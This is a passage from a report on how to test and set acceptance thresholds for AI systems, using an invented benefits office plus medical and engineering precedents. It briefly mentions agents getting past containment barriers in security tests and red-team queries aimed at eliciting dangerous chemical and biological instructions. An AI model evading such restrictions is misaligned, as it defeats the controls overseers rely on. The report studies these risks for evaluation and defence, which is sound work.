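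A supplier's record is usually only modest evidence that its next system will meet a requirement. If all of its previous *n* systems met the requirement, and the office has no other information, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. Even this figure assumes that the new system is comparable to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

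Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and then uses whichever prior consistent with them is least favourable to the claim. Suppose that the office has a probability θ, before testing, that the disclosure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, and makes no other assumption. For the claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the least favourable prior puts the remaining probability just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After *n* clean scenarios, the probability that the claim is true is at least

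θ × 0.9999ⁿ / (θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ).

| Initial probability that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean scenarios needed to be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 3,270 |

The office needs far fewer scenarios only if it already has good reason to trust the system. If it started with a probability of 50%, it would need more scenarios than the ordinary calculation requires.

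Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The least favourable prior for a limit on the failure rate can differ from the one for the probability of a year without failures, so the office would have to repeat the calculation for each claim.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which prior evidence is weak, the tests may not be independent, and more failure-free runs eventually lower the assessor's conservative confidence in the system. This can happen because a system that is not quite good enough would also be expected to pass a long series of closely related tests.

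### Testing where failures are most likely

Importance sampling deliberately includes too many of the cases most likely to fail, then corrects for this in the calculation. If a case appears with probability *P* in real use and *Q* in the test, each failure on it counts as P/Q failures:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ (P/Q for each failure).

Suppose that 1% of the invented office's applicants share a name with another claimant, and that the system discloses a record in 2% of those cases and no others. The overall rate is 1 in 5,000, or eight disclosures a year. A random test of 3,000 applications would include about 30 of these applicants, and would have a 55% chance of showing no disclosures. If these applicants made up half of the test instead, the office would see about 30 disclosures. Because they are 1% of all applicants but 50% of the test, each disclosure would count as 0.01/0.5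 = 0.02 of a failure, which gives the correct estimate of 0.6/3,000, or 1 in 5,000.

Kim and colleagues automated the search for such cases. Their program started by sampling all versions of a problem equally, then repeatedly shifted towards the names and numbers that appeared in failures. In the best case, with a model that repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43, the program needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision. On the other problems the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and often fivefold or less. The method depends on failures being concentrated in certain versions of a problem, and on inputs that a program can vary systematically. Kim and colleagues tested it only on relatively small models.

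Importance sampling also cannot rule out failures that nobody thought to look for. In the example, the other 1,500 applications contained no disclosures, but by the rule of three this shows only that the rate among ordinary applicants is below 1 in 500, which is twice the office's limit. The extra tests measure a known weakness precisely but leave fewer scenarios for finding unknown ones.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They send a random sample of prompts to a model, keep those with the most severe responses, create similar prompts and repeat the process. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage reach the next level of severity, the probability of reaching the third level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models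 produced extremely long responses. These probabilities apply to prompts generated from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a graded measure of severity. The invented office might use the number of unrelated records the system opens, but a disclosure can occur even when the system has opened none.

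Deliberately stressful scenarios are still useful for finding faults, but without known weights they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Passing them is also weaker evidence for software than for a bridge. A bridge that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that software fails on particular combinations of events, which may not look stressful.

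### Extrapolating from small probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from queries rarer than any in the test. Repeated runs help here because they measure how likely one query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if that probability is far below 1%.

The researchers convert each query's probability *p* into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with *p*. Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls roughly in a straight line:

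ln(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ as + b.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. A test of 1,000 queries can then give a forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models, with queries designed to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one of 90,000 queries would obtain the instructions, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a system look safer than it is.

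For the invented office, a factor of ten could be the difference between four disclosures a year and 40. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, and the experiments did not cover changes in the kind of query between testing and use. Some failures also show no sign in other cases. If the system confuses only applicants who share a name, every other application may have a disclosure probability of zero, and a line fitted to their scores will not predict the problem.

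### Making the failure impossible

An organisation can avoid much of this testing by removing the system's ability to cause the failure. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing systems whose reliability does not depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues propose permissions and independent policy gates that the agent cannot waive.

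Suppose the invented office's database software lets the AI system open only the applicant's record and, where the rules require it, the records of other people in the household. The AI system cannot change this restriction. Disclosures can then occur only in applications that involve another household member. If these make up 5% of applications, the office can show that the overall rate is below 1 in 40,000 by showing that the rate among them is below 1 in 2,000. This takes 5,990 clean scenarios instead of 120,000.

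The saving depends on the restriction working. Pan and colleagues cite security tests in which agents got past the barriers meant to contain them, so the office must test the restriction too. This should be easier than testing the AI system, because the restriction is a small piece of ordinary software with a single rule. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating safety functions into simple subsystems for much the same reason.

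Restricting an AI system's permissions can't prevent every serious failure. A hospital system that sorts patients by urgency must be able to assign low priority, so it could also assign low priority to someone who is critically ill.

Adding a second AI system as a checker provides weaker evidence than a restriction does. If the system failed in 1 in 1,000 cases and the checker missed 1 in 100 of those failures, 1 in 100,000 cases would be an undetected failure, but the checker may miss more because it may find the same cases difficult. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of a program. In tests on a million inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Pan and colleagues report the same problem with agents built on the same model. The office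 would therefore have to measure how often the checker misses the system's actual failures.

### Why a repaired system needs a fresh test

If the test reveals a disclosure and the engineers fix the cause, rerunning the same scenarios provides little evidence about faults the test did not trigger.

Suppose the invented system has 100 separate faults, each affecting 1 in 50,000 applications, for a total failure rate of 1 in 500. A test of 2,995 applications would reveal about six of the faults. After the engineers fixed those six, the system would handle the same 2,995 applications without a failure, but its true failure rate would still be about 1 in 530.

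Real software can have many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. In another system, engineers repaired the software after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to failure at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each further improvement took proportionally more testing because the engineers had already found the most frequent faults.

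A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might make the system. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that only a long period without failures can restore confidence. The risk may be greater with a language model, since a sentence added to its instructions to prevent one disclosure could change how it handles every application. The office should therefore draw new scenarios and restart the count from zero. If it repeats this until the system passes, it should also correct for the number of attempts, as it would when testing several candidates.

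Some of the evidence gathered before a system was changed may still count toward the new version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods for carrying it over. These methods require the assessor to justify assumptions such as that the change improved the system, which is often in doubt.

### What a safety case adds

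A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Pan and colleagues describe a similar document, the reliability case, which also lists the changes that would make its evidence outdated, such as a new model or different tools.

For the invented office, the claim would be that the system discloses no more than one record a year on average. The 5,990 clean scenarios support this only if the database restriction works, the household applications are representative and the grader recognises disclosures. The safety case would give evidence for each of these conditions, such as results from trying to bypass the restriction and from checking whether the grader finds planted disclosures. An outside reviewer could then challenge any step.

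Writing the argument down also shows which doubts matter most. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that each assumption is true separately. Suppose the office is 95% sure that the restriction works, and that without it the system would disclose 40 records a year. The 5% doubt adds an average of two disclosures a year, already twice the limit. Running more household scenarios without a failure would not reduce that figure, so the office should test the restriction next.

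## How to set an accuracy or consistency threshold

An acceptance threshold is a value that an organisation sets before testing and that a system must be shown to meet before anyone relies on it. Statistics can help establish whether a system meets the threshold, but the organisation has to justify the threshold itself on other grounds, such as the harm that errors cause, how well people make the same decisions now, or what the people affected are entitled to. The benefits office in this report's invented example needs all three, because each accounts for something the other two leave out.

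### What the errors cost

Suppose that a wrong refusal costs $2,000, including the applicant's hardship and the work of an appeal, and that a wrong approval costs $500 (both figures are invented). On 10,000 applications, system B makes 270 wrong refusals and 100 wrong approvals, which cost

270 × $2,000 + 100 × $500 = $590,000.

System C makes 90 wrong refusals and 280 wrong approvals, which cost $320,000. The clerks who now decide applications make 180 wrong refusals and 150 wrong approvals, which cost $435,000. C does the least harm, even though the clerks are more accurate, at 96.7% against 96.3% for each system. B does more harm than approving everyone, which would cost $500,000.

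The best choice depends on how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong approval.

| Cost of a wrong refusal | System B | System C | Clerks | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $117,500 | $162,500 | $120,000 | $500,000 |
| $500 | $185,000 | $185,000 | $165,000 | $500,000 |
| $2,000 | $590,000 | $320,000 | $435,000 | $500,000 |
| $5,000 | $1,400,000 | $590,000 | $975,000 | $500,000 |

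(All rows are for 10,000 applications, with a wrong approval costing $500.)

C does the least harm when a wrong refusal costs between about 1.4 and 8 times as much as a wrong approval, so the office only has to agree that the ratio is in that range, not on an exact figure for hardship. Above 8, approving everyone would cost the least if the same people applied, but many more ineligible people would apply once they heard that everyone was approved. C's advantage also depends on how many applicants are eligible. If only half were, B would cost $550,000 and C $800,000.

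The same calculation gives a threshold. If *x* is the wrong-refusal rate and *y* the wrong-approval rate, the average cost per application in dollars is

0.9 × 2,000x + 0.1 × 500y = 1,800x + 50y.

The clerks' errors cost $43.50 per application, so a system does less harm than the clerks if its errors cost less than that. Keeping wrong refusals below 1.5% and wrong approvals below 33% would ensure this, because 1,800 × 0.015 + 50 × 0.33 = 43.50. A system that wrongly refuses more than 2.4% of eligible applicants can't match the clerks, even if it never makes a wrong approval.

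These costs are also estimates. C's cost has a margin of error of about $40,000 when measured on 10,000 applications. If it were measured on 1,000 and scaled up, the margin would be about $125,000, which is more than the gap between C and the clerks.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends ordinary benefit-cost tests for algorithms in government, according to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). Such tests require an organisation to state how bad it thinks each error is, but they allow any harm if the benefits are large enough. For example, C would save $460,000 a year compared with the clerks. If the office valued the harm from each disclosed record at $5,000, the test would favour C even if it disclosed 90 people's records a year.

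### Comparison with the people who decide now

*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that public officials should ask whether a system would work better than the people it replaces, not whether it is perfect. Few organisations know how often their staff are wrong, so they have to measure this before they can make the comparison. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes an audit of an insurance company in which the median difference was 43% between payouts that claims adjusters set for identical claims, and 55% between prices that underwriters set for identical policies. When researchers asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

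The fairest way to compare people with the system is to give both the same cases. In the invented office, clerks would decide the test applications during their normal work, without knowing which ones were in the test, and experts would separately establish the right answers. Past decisions can't serve as the right answers, because they contain staff errors and may follow no rule that a system could learn. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared the services that caseworkers gave homeless households with the households' official need scores and with language models' rankings of them. The scores and rankings were both weak predictors of the caseworkers' decisions, and for families and young people neither predicted them at all. These disagreements don't show whether the caseworkers, the scores or the models were wrong.

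Medicine has the most studies that measure people and AI on the same decisions.

- *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, includes a study of 261 cases in which triage nurses were right 82% of the time and the AI 94%.
- *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* pooled eight studies that used the same patients for both. AI detected 88% of cancers and clinicians 77%, and AI correctly ruled out cancer in 88% of the other patients and clinicians in 80%. The studies had not tested the differences case by case, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

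The comparison should also match how the organisation will use the system. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with an AI system, while the AI alone scored 87%. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes another trial in which physicians scored about the same with GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%), although the model alone scored 92%. If clerks will review the system's decisions, the office has to test the clerks and the system together.

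### Better, or not much worse

An organisation can require a new system to be better than its staff (superiority) or allow it to be worse by up to a stated margin (non-inferiority). If *D* is the system's error rate minus the staff's, the system is superior when the whole confidence interval for *D* lies below zero, and non-inferior when the whole interval lies below the margin.

Non-inferiority makes sense when the system offers another benefit, such as speed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested AI support for breast screening in Sweden this way. They randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round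 or within two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening* gives the non-inferiority margin as 20%.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Sánchez reports the ratio as 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. The interval included 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers. AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which was a reason to accept non-inferiority.

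A result that is not statistically significant does not show non-inferiority, although people often treat it as if it did. The review of point-of-care imaging lists one AI system as non-inferior with a p-value of 0.10. That system detected 53 of 56 cases and correctly cleared 79% of the other patients, while a radiologist detected all 56 cases and correctly cleared 87%. A p-value of 0.10 from a test for a difference shows only that the study did not establish one, which is more likely in a smaller study.

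Margins vary widely between studies. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* allowed the AI to be up to 5 percentage points worse than clinicians at recognising heart attacks. In *Non‐Inferiority Analysis of an FHR AI Algorithm to Clinician Interpretation*, Pardasani, Becker and colleagues (2026) set a margin of 15% for software that reads fetal heart rates. Most of them worked for the manufacturer, GE HealthCare. Borrowing one of these figures would be a mistake. The invented clerks wrongly refuse 2% of eligible applicants, so a margin of 5 points would allow a system that wrongly refuses 7%.

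The office can justify a margin by comparing the extra harm it permits with the system's benefit. A margin of half a percentage point would allow 180 more wrong refusals a year and cost $360,000. If the system saved $10 of staff time on each application (also an invented figure), or $400,000 a year, the office could defend that margin but not one of 0.6 points, which would cost $432,000. It should also ask whether the people harmed by the extra errors share in the benefit. Applicants might if decisions came weeks earlier, but not if the system only reduced the office's payroll.

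The number of scenarios depends on the margin. For paired results, a one-sided 5% risk of wrongly passing and an 80% chance of passing, the office needs about

n = 6.18 × (s − D²) / (margin − D)²

eligible applications, where *s* is the share on which exactly one of the two, clerk or system, is wrong. If C wrongly refuses 1%, the clerks 2%, and *s* is 2.6%, the office needs about 1,600 applications to show superiority (a margin of zero) and 710 to show non-inferiority with a margin of half a point. If the system were only as good as the clerks and *s* were 3.6%, the same margin would require about 8,900.

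If the office replaced its system four times and compared each new system only with the last, the wrong-refusal rate could rise by half a percentage point each time and end up at twice the clerks' rate. The office should therefore compare every new system with the clerks' original rate. That rate may itself be unacceptably high, in which case matching it isn't enough.

### Limits that an average gain cannot offset

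A rights-based limit applies no matter how much good the system does elsewhere. The hypothetical office sets one for disclosures, at an average of one a year. A limit of zero would express the principle better, but no test could show that a system met it. The office therefore needs both a tolerable rate and a duty to remove the causes of disclosures wherever it can, for example by restricting which records the system can open.

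Averages also hide harm to groups. The invented system that wrongly refused 1% of eligible applicants overall but 5% of the self-employed would meet the 1.5% limit from the cost calculation. It would fail a separate limit of 2% for every group the office has named.

Such limits can rule out a system that would be an improvement. If clerks wrongly refuse 6% of self-employed applicants today, rejecting a system that wrongly refuses 5% leaves those applicants worse off. The office should therefore measure the clerks' rate in each group before it sets the limit. If that rate is 2% in every group, a 2% limit means that no group does worse than it does now, which is easy to explain to the people concerned. If the clerks' rate is much higher for one group, the office could release the better system on condition that staff check every refusal in that group until the rate falls.

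Accountable officials should decide which harms deserve a limit of this kind, because statistical methods cannot determine which ones do. The officials should hear from applicants first.

### One system repeating one mistake

The strongest objection to replacing many clerks with one system is that its errors can fall on the same people again and again. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer or lender does not in itself wrong anyone, but that the same decision repeated across a whole sector can shut a person out of it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that Creel and Hellman see this as a problem even if the excluded people don't belong to any recognised social group.

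Suppose that each of the office's 36,000 eligible applicants also applies for three other benefits with similar rules. If clerks wrongly refuse 2% of applications, independently each time, they make 2,880 wrong refusals, but almost certainly nobody is refused all four benefits. If one system decides all four and wrongly refuses the same 1% of people every time, it makes 1,440 wrong refusals, but 360 people are refused all four benefits. The system has the lower expected cost if every wrong refusal counts equally. The clerks would have the lower expected cost only if one person being refused four times were more than twice as bad as four people being refused once each, which is plausible for someone with no other income.

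Hedden and Raghavan reply that the objection is weaker than it seems. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, because a person one employer rejects can be next in line at another. They concede that this doesn't hold where everyone above a fixed score succeeds. Benefits work that way, since an office pays everyone who meets the rules, so their reply is little help to the invented office. They also argue that errors from a single algorithm are easier to find and correct than errors scattered among many, which does help the office.

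Using several different models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. The paper also simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Some were presumably poor candidates whom the models rightly rejected, so the figure overstates the injustice. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data made the same individuals fail repeatedly. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so a limit for each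 group would miss part of it.

One objection to replacing clerks with an AI system is that its errors may keep falling on the same people, while clerks' errors are spread around. The best reply, though only a partial one, is that clerks spread their errors because they are inconsistent, and an applicant who gets a strict clerk has done nothing to deserve it. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, counts removing this noise as a major benefit of algorithms, but warns that they can encode discrimination. It is hard to defend keeping a process that makes twice as many errors just so that different people suffer them, when an appeal can give a refused applicant a second chance directly.

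However, the appeal must be a different kind of decision. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that one grading model had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation is that the written criterion pointed clearly to the wrong answer, so every model that followed it went wrong. An appeal to a second model with the same instructions could fail in the same way. The office should send appeals to a person who can consider new evidence and question the instructions themselves. It should also tell each refused applicant the reason for the decision, including any income figure used, so that they can challenge it.

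### How consistent the system must be

An accuracy threshold does not settle how consistent a system should be. Like cases must get like answers when a published rule determines the outcome and there is enough for everyone who qualifies, as with a benefit that depends only on income and household. Consistency matters less for a system that suggests wording for letters, since several versions may be equally good. Choosing at random can even be fair when there is not enough for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. That view could justify a lottery for ten places in a housing scheme, but not for a benefit owed to everyone who qualifies.

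A consistency threshold can also start from existing practice. If the invented clerks were equally likely to err on every application, two of them would disagree on about 6.4% of applications. The office might limit disagreement between two runs of a system to 1%, so that at most about 400 of its 40,000 applicants a year would get the opposite decision on a second run. A high accuracy threshold would not guarantee this, because C's error rate of 3.7% would allow disagreement of up to about 7%.

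A system can also be consistent in a way that people dislike. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The model's decisions depended on precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. In a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply, AI models made no mistakes and human judges were inconsistent, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Posner nevertheless doubts that people want judges to follow rules strictly. The invented office's income limit does require strict rule-following, but if the rules also let staff waive the limit in cases of hardship, a system that never did so would be wrong despite being perfectly consistent.

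### Decisions made in a chain

Many systems complete a task through a series of decisions, and a threshold that seems strict for one step can be lax for the whole task. If every step must be right, errors are independent and the system never corrects itself, a system that is 99% accurate at each of 20 steps completes the task correctly 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time. To reach an overall success rate *T* over *n* steps, each step needs an accuracy of

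T^(1/n).

| Steps | Whole task correct at 99% per step | Accuracy per step for 95% of tasks to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.98% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 99.74% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.95% |

Real systems often depart from these assumptions. If the 20-step system noticed and repaired 80% of its errors, it would complete 96% of tasks correctly. It would also do better than 82% if its errors were concentrated in a few hard tasks. An early mistake that makes later ones more likely may have little effect on the failure rate, because the task has already failed, but the later mistakes can make the failure more harmful. An organisation should therefore set the threshold for the completed task and use the per-step figures only to judge whether that threshold is realistic.

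One organisation's decision can also affect another's. If a housing department accepts the invented office's refusal as proof that someone has too much income, an applicant can lose two benefits because of one error. The office should then count a wrong refusal as more harmful in its calculation, which lowers the rate of wrong refusals it can accept.

### Why 95% or 99% cannot serve everywhere

Even one office, the invented one, needs very different thresholds for different types of error. It can accept wrongly approving up to 33% of ineligible applicants, wrongly refusing up to 1.5% of eligible ones, and disclosures in no more than 1 in 40,000 applications. A general standard of 95% would allow 1,800 wrong refusals and 2,000 disclosures a year. A general standard of 99% would still allow 400 disclosures a year, and system C would fail it because of its wrong approvals, although C does less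 harm than the clerks.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an error. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They recommend stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy.

Part of the appeal of a 95% threshold may come from confusing it with the 95% confidence level that researchers conventionally use. A confidence level describes how strong the evidence is and has no bearing on how accurate a system should be. An organisation can also choose a higher confidence level where a wrong release would do more damage. For 99% confidence about disclosures, the invented office would need 9,208 clean household applications, instead of 5,990 for 95%.

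### A rule written before the test

The office can now write down its rule. The system has to meet every limit in the table with 95% confidence.

| Metric | Limit | Test cases | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, overall | 1.5% | 4,500 eligible applications | 53 |
| Wrong refusals, each named group | 2% | 1,300 eligible applications from the group | 17 |
| Wrong approvals | 33% | 750 ineligible applications | 225 |
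| Disclosed records | 1 in 40,000 | 5,990 applications involving another household member | 0 |
| Different decisions on two runs | 1% | 1,200 applications, run once as written and once reworded | 6 |

(All figures are invented. The disclosure limit also requires evidence that the restriction on opening other records works.)

The first three limits come from the cost calculation and the clerks' record, and the last two from what applicants are entitled to. The office should add a limit on referrals to staff, since a system can raise its accuracy by deciding fewer cases. A system with C's error rates, a wrong-refusal rate of 1% in each group and a disagreement rate of 0.3% would have about a 90% chance of passing each error or consistency test. To have the same chance of passing the disclosure test, it would need a true disclosure rate of about 1 in 57,000 among the household applications.

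If self-employed people were the only named group, about 450 of them would already be in the main sample, and the office would need another 850. Establishing the right answers for about 6,100 applications at $40 each would cost roughly $244,000, but C would reduce harm by $460,000 a year.

The rule must also state what happens after a failure. If the system discloses a record, the office does not release the system, and after a repair it repeats the test with 5,990 new applications. If the system misses any other limit, the clerks continue to decide applications while the supplier works on the system. The office should decide in advance how many attempts to allow and adjust each limit for that number. For example, if it allows two attempts, it could plan each at a 2.5% risk.

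When a system narrowly misses the threshold, people will press for an exception. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank's record of an agent list any exceptions and accepted risks, as well as the changes that would void the result, such as a new type of action or the removal of a safeguard. The office's rule should likewise name the official who may grant an exception and require that person to publish the reasons, but it should allow no exceptions for disclosed records.

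## Thresholds used in medicine, transport and public administration

The invented office's rule sets a limit, a sample size and a maximum number of failures for each metric. The closest real precedent comes from medicine. Engineering, driving and public administration set their requirements differently, and some set no number.

### The trial behind the first autonomous diagnostic system

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of a patient's eyes and reports whether the disease is more than mild, without a doctor reading the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in any field of medicine.

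*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that supported the decision, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded those images without knowing the system's results. Their majority verdict was the reference standard. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

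| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Rate the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Participants analysed | 198 with the disease | 621 without it |
| Correct results | 173 (87.4%) | 556 (89.5%) |
| Lower confidence bound | 81.1% | 86.5% |

(The bounds are one-sided, at 97.5% confidence.)

The IDx-DR trial gave strong evidence that the system's sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above 85%. The system is usually said to have beaten targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the statistical test compared the results with lower figures of 75% and 77.5%. Both observed rates exceeded their targets, but the lower confidence bound did so only for specificity. If the true sensitivity were 87%, the trial would have needed about 2,400 people with the disease to have an 80% chance of showing, with the same confidence, that sensitivity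 exceeded 85%. About a quarter of the participants analysed had the disease, so this would have required around 10,000 people in total.

The researchers planned for 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. The sample-size formula used for the invented office gives the same numbers if the true rates match the targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the system has an 85% chance of passing the sensitivity test and a 90% chance of passing the specificity test. The targets therefore served as planning assumptions, like the 97% system in the office's calculation. The acceptance thresholds were 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity.

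### Why the trial used those limits

Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, and Abràmoff and colleagues both attribute the targets to expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. Neither derives them from the harm that errors cause. Expected enrolment is a weak justification because it determines what a trial can show, not what patients need.

The FDA's reasons for accepting the system are stronger. A false alarm sends a patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway. A missed case delays treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may find it. The second reason depends on patients coming back, but Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half have their eyes examined as often as recommended.

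The comparison with existing care also favoured the system. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. Many other patients were never examined, so existing care detected none of their cases.

The headline results exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial. For 40 of them, the reading centre had no complete grading. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still high enough to rule out 75%. The system gave no result for the other 33 because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the observed sensitivity to 83%. That may be too harsh, since under the FDA's labelling clinics should retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

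The trial also shows how much test conditions affect results. An almost identical version of the system had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to a stricter answer key, lower-quality photographs taken by novices and less selective choice of patients.

In a separate study of consistency, three operators used two cameras to photograph 24 people ten times each. Innolitics reports 99.6% agreement across the 240 sets of photographs, because 23 people got the same result every time and one got a different result once. But with only 24 people in the study, the true share of patients who would get inconsistent results could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

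### What the FDA requires now

The FDA regulation for IDx-DR and similar devices sets no minimum accuracy, but it requires manufacturers to report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, each with a confidence interval. They must test the device under the expected conditions of use and measure how much results vary between operators and cameras. They also may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification, which would be the same mistake as counting repeated runs of one scenario as new scenarios.

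Another manufacturer chose different limits for the same task. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the manufacturer, report three studies of its system, AEYE-DS. In the first, the goals were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. The system achieved 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and the lower ends of the 95% intervals, 83.3% and 88.2%, exceeded the goals. The percentages imply that only 57 participants had the disease, of whom the system detected 53. This small sample was enough because the observed sensitivity was 11 points above the goal. In the other two studies, which used a handheld camera, the lower ends of the intervals for sensitivity were 79% and 80%, so neither study alone would show a sensitivity above 82%.

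The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year, according to Grayde ai's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a company press release. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance from August 2025 on plans for updating AI devices. If the FDA accepts such a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Broader guidance on testing and managing AI devices has been a draft since January 2025. Finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, along with drafting guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

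Generative AI, such as a language model that answers patients' questions, is harder to test because its inputs and outputs are open-ended. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that proposes assessing such devices partly the way physicians are assessed. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. Developers would first test clinical knowledge, safety and communication on benchmarks, then confirm the results under clinical conditions, using anything from past patient records to a randomised trial. The evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper is not guidance and creates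 no current requirements.

### Safety integrity levels and the aviation target

Engineers in factories and chemical plants use a much stricter scale. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level applies to one safety function, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises too high. The standard gives one set of limits for functions needed no more than once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously.

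| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (other functions) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
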